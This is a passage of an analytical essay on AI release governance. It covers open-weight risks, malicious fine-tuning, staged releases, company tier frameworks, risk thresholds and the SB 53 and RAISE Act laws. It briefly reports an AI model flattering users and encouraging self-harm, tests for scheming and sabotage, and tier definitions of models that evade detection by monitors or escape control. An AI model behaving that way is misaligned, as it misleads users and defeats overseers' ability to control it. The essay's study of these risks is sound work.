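Anthropic's lattice attack would not count as dangerous in itself, because it needs a machine that nobody can build. Anthropic's earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, does not qualify either, because HAWK was only a candidate in a US selection process and no working system depended on it. The same mathematics could have been dangerous in itself if banks had already adopted HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the process, and the newsletter qtonicquantum reports that they did so about 17 hours after the attack became public,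 although Anthropic had told them about it in June. It is impossible to tell whether the discovery behind the NSA's warning qualifies without knowing what it is and how much computing power it needs.

A dangerous finding becomes less dangerous as people replace the systems it breaks, although it can still expose old data that someone has copied. The capability that produced it lasts longer, because the model can look for another weakness in the replacement. So a developer can restrict the model, but it must also decide whom to tell about the finding and when.

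Secrecy protects people while they replace the vulnerable system, but it may not last. If one company's model found a weakness, a rival's may find it too, and the NSA spoke of discoveries by more than one company. Immediate publication would let every cryptographer check the result, but any attacker could use it before banks and governments had changed their systems.

Knodel argues for private disclosure to experts first, and says that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She points out that even announcing that the review group existed started rumours of a disaster. Prince's hints may have persuaded some companies to upgrade sooner, but they had a similar problem, because nobody outside the briefing could check them and they showed attackers where to look.

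## Open weights as a choice of release

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, just as it can't take back a dangerous finding it has published. It can quickly shut down a chatbot, but it can't delete the weights from the computers of everyone who has downloaded them. People disagree about whether this makes publishing weights dangerous in itself or only increases the dangers the model already had.

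### Danger or multiplier?

Publishing a model's weights changes who can use its capabilities and what obstacles those users face. The capabilities themselves are the same immediately after release as before.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year try to misuse a hosted model. The provider's refusals and monitoring stop 95% of them, and 1% of the remaining 50 cause a serious harm, resulting in 0.5 harms a year. If the provider publishes the weights, nobody stops the other 950, and the figure rises twentyfold to 10 harms a year. If the model were useless for causing such harm, the figure would be zero with or without the release, so in this sense openness multiplies a danger that already exists.

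The multiplier varies a lot. If the provider had stopped only half of the misusers, publishing would only have doubled the harm. The multiplier also depends on hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced users. But they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. This happens routinely, and the hosting site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for models modified to stop refusing requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

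Because an open release is permanent, the multiplier grows over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that after an open release, the developer can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over three million downloads a month. In the invented case, a provider that noticed the misuse after three months and withdrew its hosted model would have limited the harm to about 0.125 incidents. The open version would cause 50 over five years, 400 times as many, unless defences improved.

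Treating openness as a multiplier of what a model can do on the day of release understates the risk, because people who have the weights can also add abilities. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. The company that published the original model may not have given it this ability, but the modified copy is harmful in itself. A developer therefore has to consider what others could easily turn the model into.

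Openness is a condition, not a capability, so it falls outside the three classes. Like weak defences, it can combine with a risk-increasing capability and so change that capability's class. Someone who wants a hosted model to carry out a whole cyberattack must first deceive the provider and avoid its monitoring. Someone who has the weights may need little more than the decision to attack. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, and judging it by what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights.

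Releasing a model's weights also multiplies its benefits. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate its own break-in. Because openness multiplies both benefits and harms, whether to publish the weights depends on what the particular model can do.

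### From closed access to full download

Developers also have options between keeping a model secret and giving it to everyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access and puts the important boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights. The table shows what a developer gives up as access widens toward that point.

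| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless they work for the company | Everything |
| Hosted chatbot or programming interface | Send requests | Monitor, refuse, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on the company's servers | Inspect the training data and the result |
| Download for approved users | Run and modify the model privately | Choose the recipients, but not control their copies |
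| Public download | The same, for anyone | Publish advice and newer versions |
| Public download with training data and code | Reproduce and study the whole process | Publish advice and newer versions |

A model released only to approved users can become public without the developer intending it. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Licences also offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

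In a staged release, a developer moves down the table gradually. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version with 124 million parameters but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists had released a replica, so the delay kept the technology from outsiders for about six months. GPT-2's prose now looks harmless, but the delay gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise machine-written text.

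The Chinese company Z.ai recently delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with more dangerous abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the two-week delay on 14 August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, write that vetted security partners tried the model first, then a wider group got hosted access, and the weights came last.

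Two weeks is enough to run more tests, but it gives defenders little time to prepare. If organisations take 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws, as Verizon estimated, they would fix about 16% in 14 days, and only where a patch already existed. A staged release can prevent a mistake only if the developer is willing to stop. If the weights will come out on a fixed date whatever the early users find, the earlier stages can still improve the documentation.

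### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Since a developer can't correct an open release, it has to find out beforehand what other people could modify the model to do. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI then compared the results with other models.

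For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking tasks like those in ExploitGym.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level in both areas. OpenAI concluded that, compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but did not "substantially advance the frontier". These results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

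The comparison with o3 uses a fixed standard, OpenAI's High threshold. If o3 is below High and the worst version of gpt-oss is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is below High too. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, and its baseline changes whenever someone publishes another open model. The comparison with o3 is the better reason for releasing gpt-oss, provided that OpenAI rated o3 correctly.

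In biology, the margin was narrow on at least one test. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A gap of 1.2 points could easily come from the choice of questions. Both models also did nearly as well as experts on paper, but the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models showed that such scores may mean little for novices. Zhang summarises the study as finding that gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI's.

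OpenAI could only find the most dangerous version of the model that its own researchers knew how to make in 2025. They were probably more skilled than most attackers, so the study may overestimate what a criminal could have done in the first few months. But the weights will still be available when training methods and tools have improved, and OpenAI can't reverse the release. A safety margin for an open model should therefore allow for several years of other people's progress. Even so, malicious fine-tuning provides much better evidence than an ordinary test, which measures a version of the model that attackers have no reason to use.

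### Inkling and the question of readiness

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the open models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company asks before a release whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its guardrails, and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning roughly whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. A model that is too risky to release today could therefore become safe to release unchanged once defences improve.

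The company's staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, then for ordinary misuse, and then with harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, mixed with innocent prompts that looked similar. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to try to bring out their worst capabilities, much as OpenAI had done.

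Thinking Machines found that its internal results for Inkling were in line with those of other open models, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. It recognised that this comparison was not enough, because a model can make harmful abilities easier to use even if it is no more capable than its rivals. It therefore also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility or how far it can be customised would help attackers.

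The conclusion mostly answers the first question. Nobody measured how ready hospitals or water companies were for Inkling. The company in effect assumed that if the world was coping with existing open models, it would cope with one more that resembled them. This is reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but the comparison would no longer help with the first open model to have a new dangerous ability. The company would then have to show that defences were adequate, and it hasn't yet said what evidence would be enough.

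### How far open models trail

Defenders have as long to prepare as open models take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a similar result. It found that this open model, released in June, had cyber abilities like those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February, and overall abilities like those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December.

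The lag used to be longer, or at least less certain. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, from the research organisation Epoch AI. If the British estimate applied to Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027.

There is reason to expect open models to take longer to catch up on the most dangerous skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the open model from Moonshot that had alarmed Silicon Valley that month. On 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. A model can evidently be a few months behind on an average of many tasks and much further behind on the ones that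 matter most. However, on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in response to GLM-5.3 that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, compared models' safeguards as well as their abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, which left the comparison of the two models' cyber abilities incomplete. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed but agreed that they allowed help with developing exploits.

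Refusals are still worth measuring in an open-weight model, even though users can remove them, because they stop people who don't know how to remove them or don't bother, and they protect users who never wanted dangerous material. But they add very little protection against a determined attacker. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse as often as Opus, a skilled team could have removed the refusals and shared the modified model. So SaferAI's result is better evidence of how careful Z.ai was than of how much safer a more careful open release would have been.

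### DeepSeek's three levels

In December 2026 DeepSeek, whose open models had made it famous, published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable ones. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, the summary on the company's transparency pages sorts models into three levels:

| Level | Ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | DeepSeek may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
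| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails, with staged release to be considered |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows and documents a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is the limit beyond which DeepSeek considers risk unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that limit and the risk left after safeguards. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that DeepSeek compares models separately in each area, and that a model approved for its website or API still needs separate approval for download. Inc. Russia adds that an internal ethics committee approves L2 releases, and that a model is classed as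 L3 if it reaches the frontier in even one area. If DeepSeek can't show a margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

Imagine that DeepSeek finishes a new model this winter and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. All the scores are invented.

| Area | New model | Best open model | Best model anywhere | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 70 | 85 | L3 |
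| Chemical and biological threats | 66 | 62 | 80 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

The cyber score makes this an L3 model, although it is unremarkable at everything else. DeepSeek may still sell access to it, but must keep the weights private unless it can document a margin.

In March an American company releases a closed model that scores 95 in cyber. DeepSeek's model is now behind the frontier but still ahead of every open model, so it would be at L2 if DeepSeek assessed it again. In July a less careful company publishes an open model that scores 88 in cyber and 70 in biology. DeepSeek's model has not changed and still scores 86 in cyber, but it is now at L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish the weights it withheld in the winter. With a lag of four to seven months, the full drop to L1 could take about half a year.

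DeepSeek could reply that by July anyone who wants such a model can download a better one, so its own release would add little. Defenders would also have had half a year to prepare. But this is the marginal-risk argument again, and small additions can accumulate. The red-line analysis is the only part of the policy that assesses absolute risk, and it applies at L2 and L3 but is not among the published conditions for L1. So the published policy no longer requires it once another company has released a more dangerous model. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring the analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its rivals have released.

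The moving comparison has one advantage over a fixed threshold, because one company's restraint tightens the rules for another. If other open developers hold back, the best open model does not improve, and DeepSeek's next model is more likely to need the stricter checks.

Much also depends on how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. The Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company as basing its red lines mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. DeepSeek assesses its own models and records the safety margin internally, so outsiders may never see the calculation. When it tests models for open release, it switches off the filters that surround the hosted model, but this is a weaker test than malicious fine-tuning, in which the tester also retrains the model. The policy is still a considerable change for the Chinese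 AI industry. The same report cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

### Who wants to restrict open weights?

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported to the president on open models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence on capabilities and misuse, compare the risks with those of closed models and other technologies, and be ready to restrict a model if the evidence justified it. This was sensible when the best open models could do little that was dangerous. But the agency did not say what evidence would be enough, and a government that waits for proof that a model has caused harm can't undo its release.

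Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American research. Technology companies responded by signing an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

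The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control or easily trace modified versions, but they oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also consider it risky to rely on a few closed models, which people can steal or misuse and which may fail in ways outsiders can't see. When more people examine a model, more people find its flaws, as happened with open-source software.

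The comparison with open-source software holds only in part. Maintainers can fix a flaw that a volunteer finds, and everyone can then install the new version. If a researcher finds that an open model helps with making nerve agents, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to make nerve agents will keep using the old one. The argument about concentrated power is stronger. Letting three companies decide who may use powerful AI would create dangers that a count of expected attacks doesn't include. Many signatories also make money by building on open models or selling the hardware that runs them.

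Commercial interest is just as much of a problem among opponents of open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI signed the letter within days of that article, but Anthropic did not.

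Amodei explained why in a post for Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect his company from competitors but do nothing about terrorists, because the ban would be unlikely to apply to them. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, including those from China. He doubted that broad access favours defenders. He also rejected the letter's claim that openness necessarily helps people develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

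Judging models one at a time fits the view of openness as a multiplier, since publishing a harmless model does little harm. But Amodei's post doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the test. If the developer may not publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on dangerous open models, which may in time include every open model near the frontier. Scott Alexander makes roughly this complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic leaves readers to draw the obvious conclusion from its statement.

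Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, also doubts the supporters' case. He values open models because only they can really belong to their users, but he would be surprised if defenders could prevent every disaster, and he expects open release to prove unsustainable. He still opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly to them, and that misuse will probably start small. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and since most bioterrorist attacks so far have killed nobody, he thinks the first one that kills two people would lead to a ban.

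The obvious problem with this plan is that a government that panics can forbid the next release but can't recall the models already downloaded. If the help a model gives doubled every four months, models would go from making users twice as effective to a thousand times as effective in about three years, and a ban passed a year after the first attack would leave models that make users about 16 times as effective in circulation. If it doubled every month, the same increase would take nine months and the ban would come too late. Alexander admits that there might be no attack during the short interval in which a warning would be useful. He thinks hacking alone will alarm governments soon enough, and it may, but a government alarmed about hacking might not restrict models whose main danger is biological.

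The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* favours acting sooner. It argues that publishing models that let people easily make biological weapons would kill many people in expectation, because defences such as DNA screening are still poor. It agrees that much better defences would reduce the risk and could eventually remove it. The two essays differ mainly about how much warning there will be, which nobody has measured. Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to be stricter about open models with biological abilities than about those with cyber abilities, because small cyberattacks happen every day and provide the warning Alexander is counting on.

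### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Much of this dispute would disappear if developers could remove a model's dangerous capabilities before publishing it. The most promising method is to filter the training data. Safeguards added after training mostly suppress knowledge that the model still has, so further training can bring it back. Filtering keeps the model from learning the subject in the first place, so an attacker has to train it on that subject from the beginning.

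There is good evidence that filtering training data can work in biology. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that filtered models resist malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, and perform no worse on unrelated tasks. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

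But when OpenAI tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss, it was ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because companies rarely publish how much data they removed. According to Casper and colleagues, results so far suggest that removing a whole field of science seems to make a lasting difference, while removing a narrow topic does not, perhaps because a model can work out the missing part from related material.

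If that is right, filtering also makes a model less useful for some legitimate work. A filter that causes "no loss on unrelated tasks" can still hinder a vaccine researcher, whose tasks are closely related to the ones it is meant to prevent. A company could publish a model with almost no knowledge of virology, a gap most people who download it would never notice, and offer the full version only to approved laboratories.

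Filtering also removes knowledge without removing the ability to reason. Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool. A trained virologist could give the model the relevant papers, but the missing knowledge remains a serious obstacle for a novice who doesn't know which papers to look for. Filtering therefore reduces the danger from novices most, and they are the main concern at the lower capability levels of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

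Cyber skills are harder to separate from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question because offensive hacking is so closely intertwined with defence. The only published result from a large model is discouraging, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still passed four fifths of Moonshot's attack test after the company had filtered the model's training data. A model that understands programs well can deduce how one will fail, whereas it can't easily deduce the properties of a particular biological virus from general chemistry.

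Another approach is to train the model in parts, so that selected abilities are concentrated in a module that the developer removes before publication. Amodei's post mentions research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio, another AI company. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale. It might suit biology well, because the developer could keep the module for vetted scientists without training a second model. In cybersecurity, it would work only if training put the ability to attack software in the module and not in the part that writes code. Until someone demonstrates that, a developer whose open model is very good at programming should assume that it is also good at hacking, and decide whether to publish it by testing what a retrained copy can do.

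## Thresholds that decide whether a model is released

Testing a retrained copy of a model produces a score, but someone still has to decide how high a score is acceptable. A company that waits until the model is finished and customers are impatient will be tempted to accept any score. A threshold sets in advance which result triggers which consequence. Classifying pathogen guidance as dangerous in itself has no effect until a rule specifies what a developer must do with a model that provides it.

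### What a threshold can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds for training compute, capability and risk. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

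A company can work out how much compute a model will need before training starts, which makes compute convenient for regulators. But compute is only loosely related to danger. Filtering virology out of the training data hardly changes the number of operations, and a small model that specialises in hacking may need far fewer operations than a general chatbot. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

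A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. Such a capability is closer to the harm, and testers can measure it, though imperfectly. But the threshold leaves out how many people want to cause the harm and how good society's defences are. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

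A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they limit what people care about. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers. If it measures both cyberattacks and pathogens in expected deaths, it may notice that it is spending most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. The company can also replace an old safeguard with a better one without changing the threshold.

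The risk is hard to estimate because nobody has a record of attacks planned with AI comparable to the data engineers have on failures across millions of flights. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model can exploit the uncertainty by choosing low estimates. Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

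They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use these to work out capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

### Converting a risk limit into a capability limit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage point, and ten groups try to cause one each year. When success is rare, the conversion is roughly:

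*increase in yearly probability = attempts per year × increase in success per attempt*

Dividing 0.1 by ten gives 0.01, so the model is allowed to raise the chance of success per attempt by about 0.01 percentage point. If each attempt now has a 0.10% chance, the limit is 0.11%. The exact chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, would then rise from 0.996% to 1.095%, an increase of 0.099 percentage point, just under the permitted 0.1.

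Nobody can measure a 0.11% chance of success directly, so testers need a threat model that divides the attack into steps. Suppose 20% of attackers can grow the pathogen, and the AI model helps only with this step. If the steps are independent, the overall limit of a one-tenth increase also applies to this step, so its success rate may rise to no more than 22%. A trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total.

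Safeguards make the limit easier to test because they allow a larger effect per attacker. If they block nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the model can help the remaining attacker ten times as much without exceeding the limit. That attacker's overall chance of success could double from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the chance of growing the pathogen could double from 20% to 40%. A trial with about 80 people in each group could usually detect the second increase. But if someone publishes a way around the safeguards, all ten attackers get the help, and the yearly probability of a successful attack rises by almost one percentage point, ten times the limit.

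The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. With two attempts a year, the model is allowed to add 0.05 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, but with fifty it is allowed to add only 0.002. A model that leads to one extra attempt uses up the whole allowance even if it doesn't help anyone succeed, because eleven attempts at 0.1% are about as risky as ten at 0.11%.

The regulator must also choose which harms to count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Separate limits for each type of harm have to be stricter than a single combined limit. For rocket launches, the American launch regulator used to set three limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million.

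Koessler and colleagues don't want a calculation like this to decide anything alone. A company might keep its capability threshold despite a high risk estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very useful. That seems right while estimates are this poor, but doing the calculation at least lets the company see which assumptions its threshold depends on.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

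OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical capability thresholds. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical capabilities create a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector", a path to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This makes sense because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape its developer's control.

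In biology, a model is High if it can help a novice create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. For High self-improvement, OpenAI requires only tighter security, not safeguards against misuse.

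OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and can request deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. The group's conclusion also reflects "holistic judgment", so a high score doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold. If the group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a second report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and the safeguards against each. The group recommends whether to deploy the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

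### When nobody can rule a danger out

Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above it. A model that fails basic laboratory questions almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, but one that answers them all correctly may or may not be able to. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as above a threshold when the company could not rule that out, as it did with Astra in August 2026.

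Whether the approach is worthwhile depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. The company should then add them if it thinks the model has more than a 2.5% chance of being dangerous.

But the approach makes ratings less informative as models improve. Once every new model gets full marks on a test, the test can't show that any of them is below the threshold, and all of them may get the higher rating. A High rating can mean either that OpenAI found the capability or that it couldn't rule it out, so the company should say which. The approach is also harder to follow at the Critical level, where it could mean stopping development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has taken this approach "out of an abundance of caution" but doesn't commit the company to taking it every time.

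### Three tiers and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 adds three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For weapons, Tier 1 covers models that add little to public sources or give experts minor help. For cyberattacks, Tier 1 also covers models that give material help with known methods. In both areas, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical.

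The tiers for loss of control are based on both a model's skill and its ability to deceive. At Tier 2, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and people monitoring it can't reliably tell whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

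No tier automatically triggers a particular set of safeguards. OpenAI considers the probability and scale of the harm that remains after safeguards, and doesn't deploy the model if this exceeds an acceptable level. This works like a risk threshold, but the framework doesn't state an acceptable probability, so outsiders can't check whether a model's risk exceeds it. OpenAI also records why it accepted the risk and what could invalidate that reasoning.

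The rewritten Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's November rating of GPT-6 Cyber, reported by CNA, still used the old levels.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside customers. It also believes developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make those for AI equally rigorous.

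### What legislators choose to define

A legislature can base a threshold on a model's dangerous abilities, the harm that might follow, the risk of that harm, or the size of the model. California's SB 1047 moved from ability to harm as legislators amended it in 2024. Early drafts defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model. These harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An ability counted even if it appeared only after experts had retrained the model, so the developer couldn't test only the version it planned to sell.

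The final text prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", meaning harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. The text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, and he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is mainly an objection to selecting models by size, and it would apply to either definition.

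A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. If criminals closely direct a model during a cyberattack, the cyberattack provision probably doesn't apply, however much damage results. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

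A model can "materially contribute" without being the only or main cause, and the law doesn't specify how large its contribution must be. OpenAI's version in the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to more than 50 fatalities and leaves out serious injuries. An incident that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would meet California's number but not OpenAI's. But OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm, so its definition may still cover such an incident.

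SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, a category that includes general chatbots. A developer can use this exclusion if the information is in a library, but not if it is only available from a rival's chatbot, so the baseline of public information doesn't rise with every release. If a model combines facts from 200 scientific papers into one usable protocol, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because each fact is public but the protocol isn't. It also wouldn't cover a model's diagnosis of a failed cell culture from a photograph.

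SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework containing their own thresholds, follow it, and report serious incidents. It doesn't prohibit the release of dangerous models. The law specifies how severe the harm must be but lets companies set the capability thresholds. Its only limit on probability is that the risk must be "material".

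New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that removed the ban and brought the definitions close to California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

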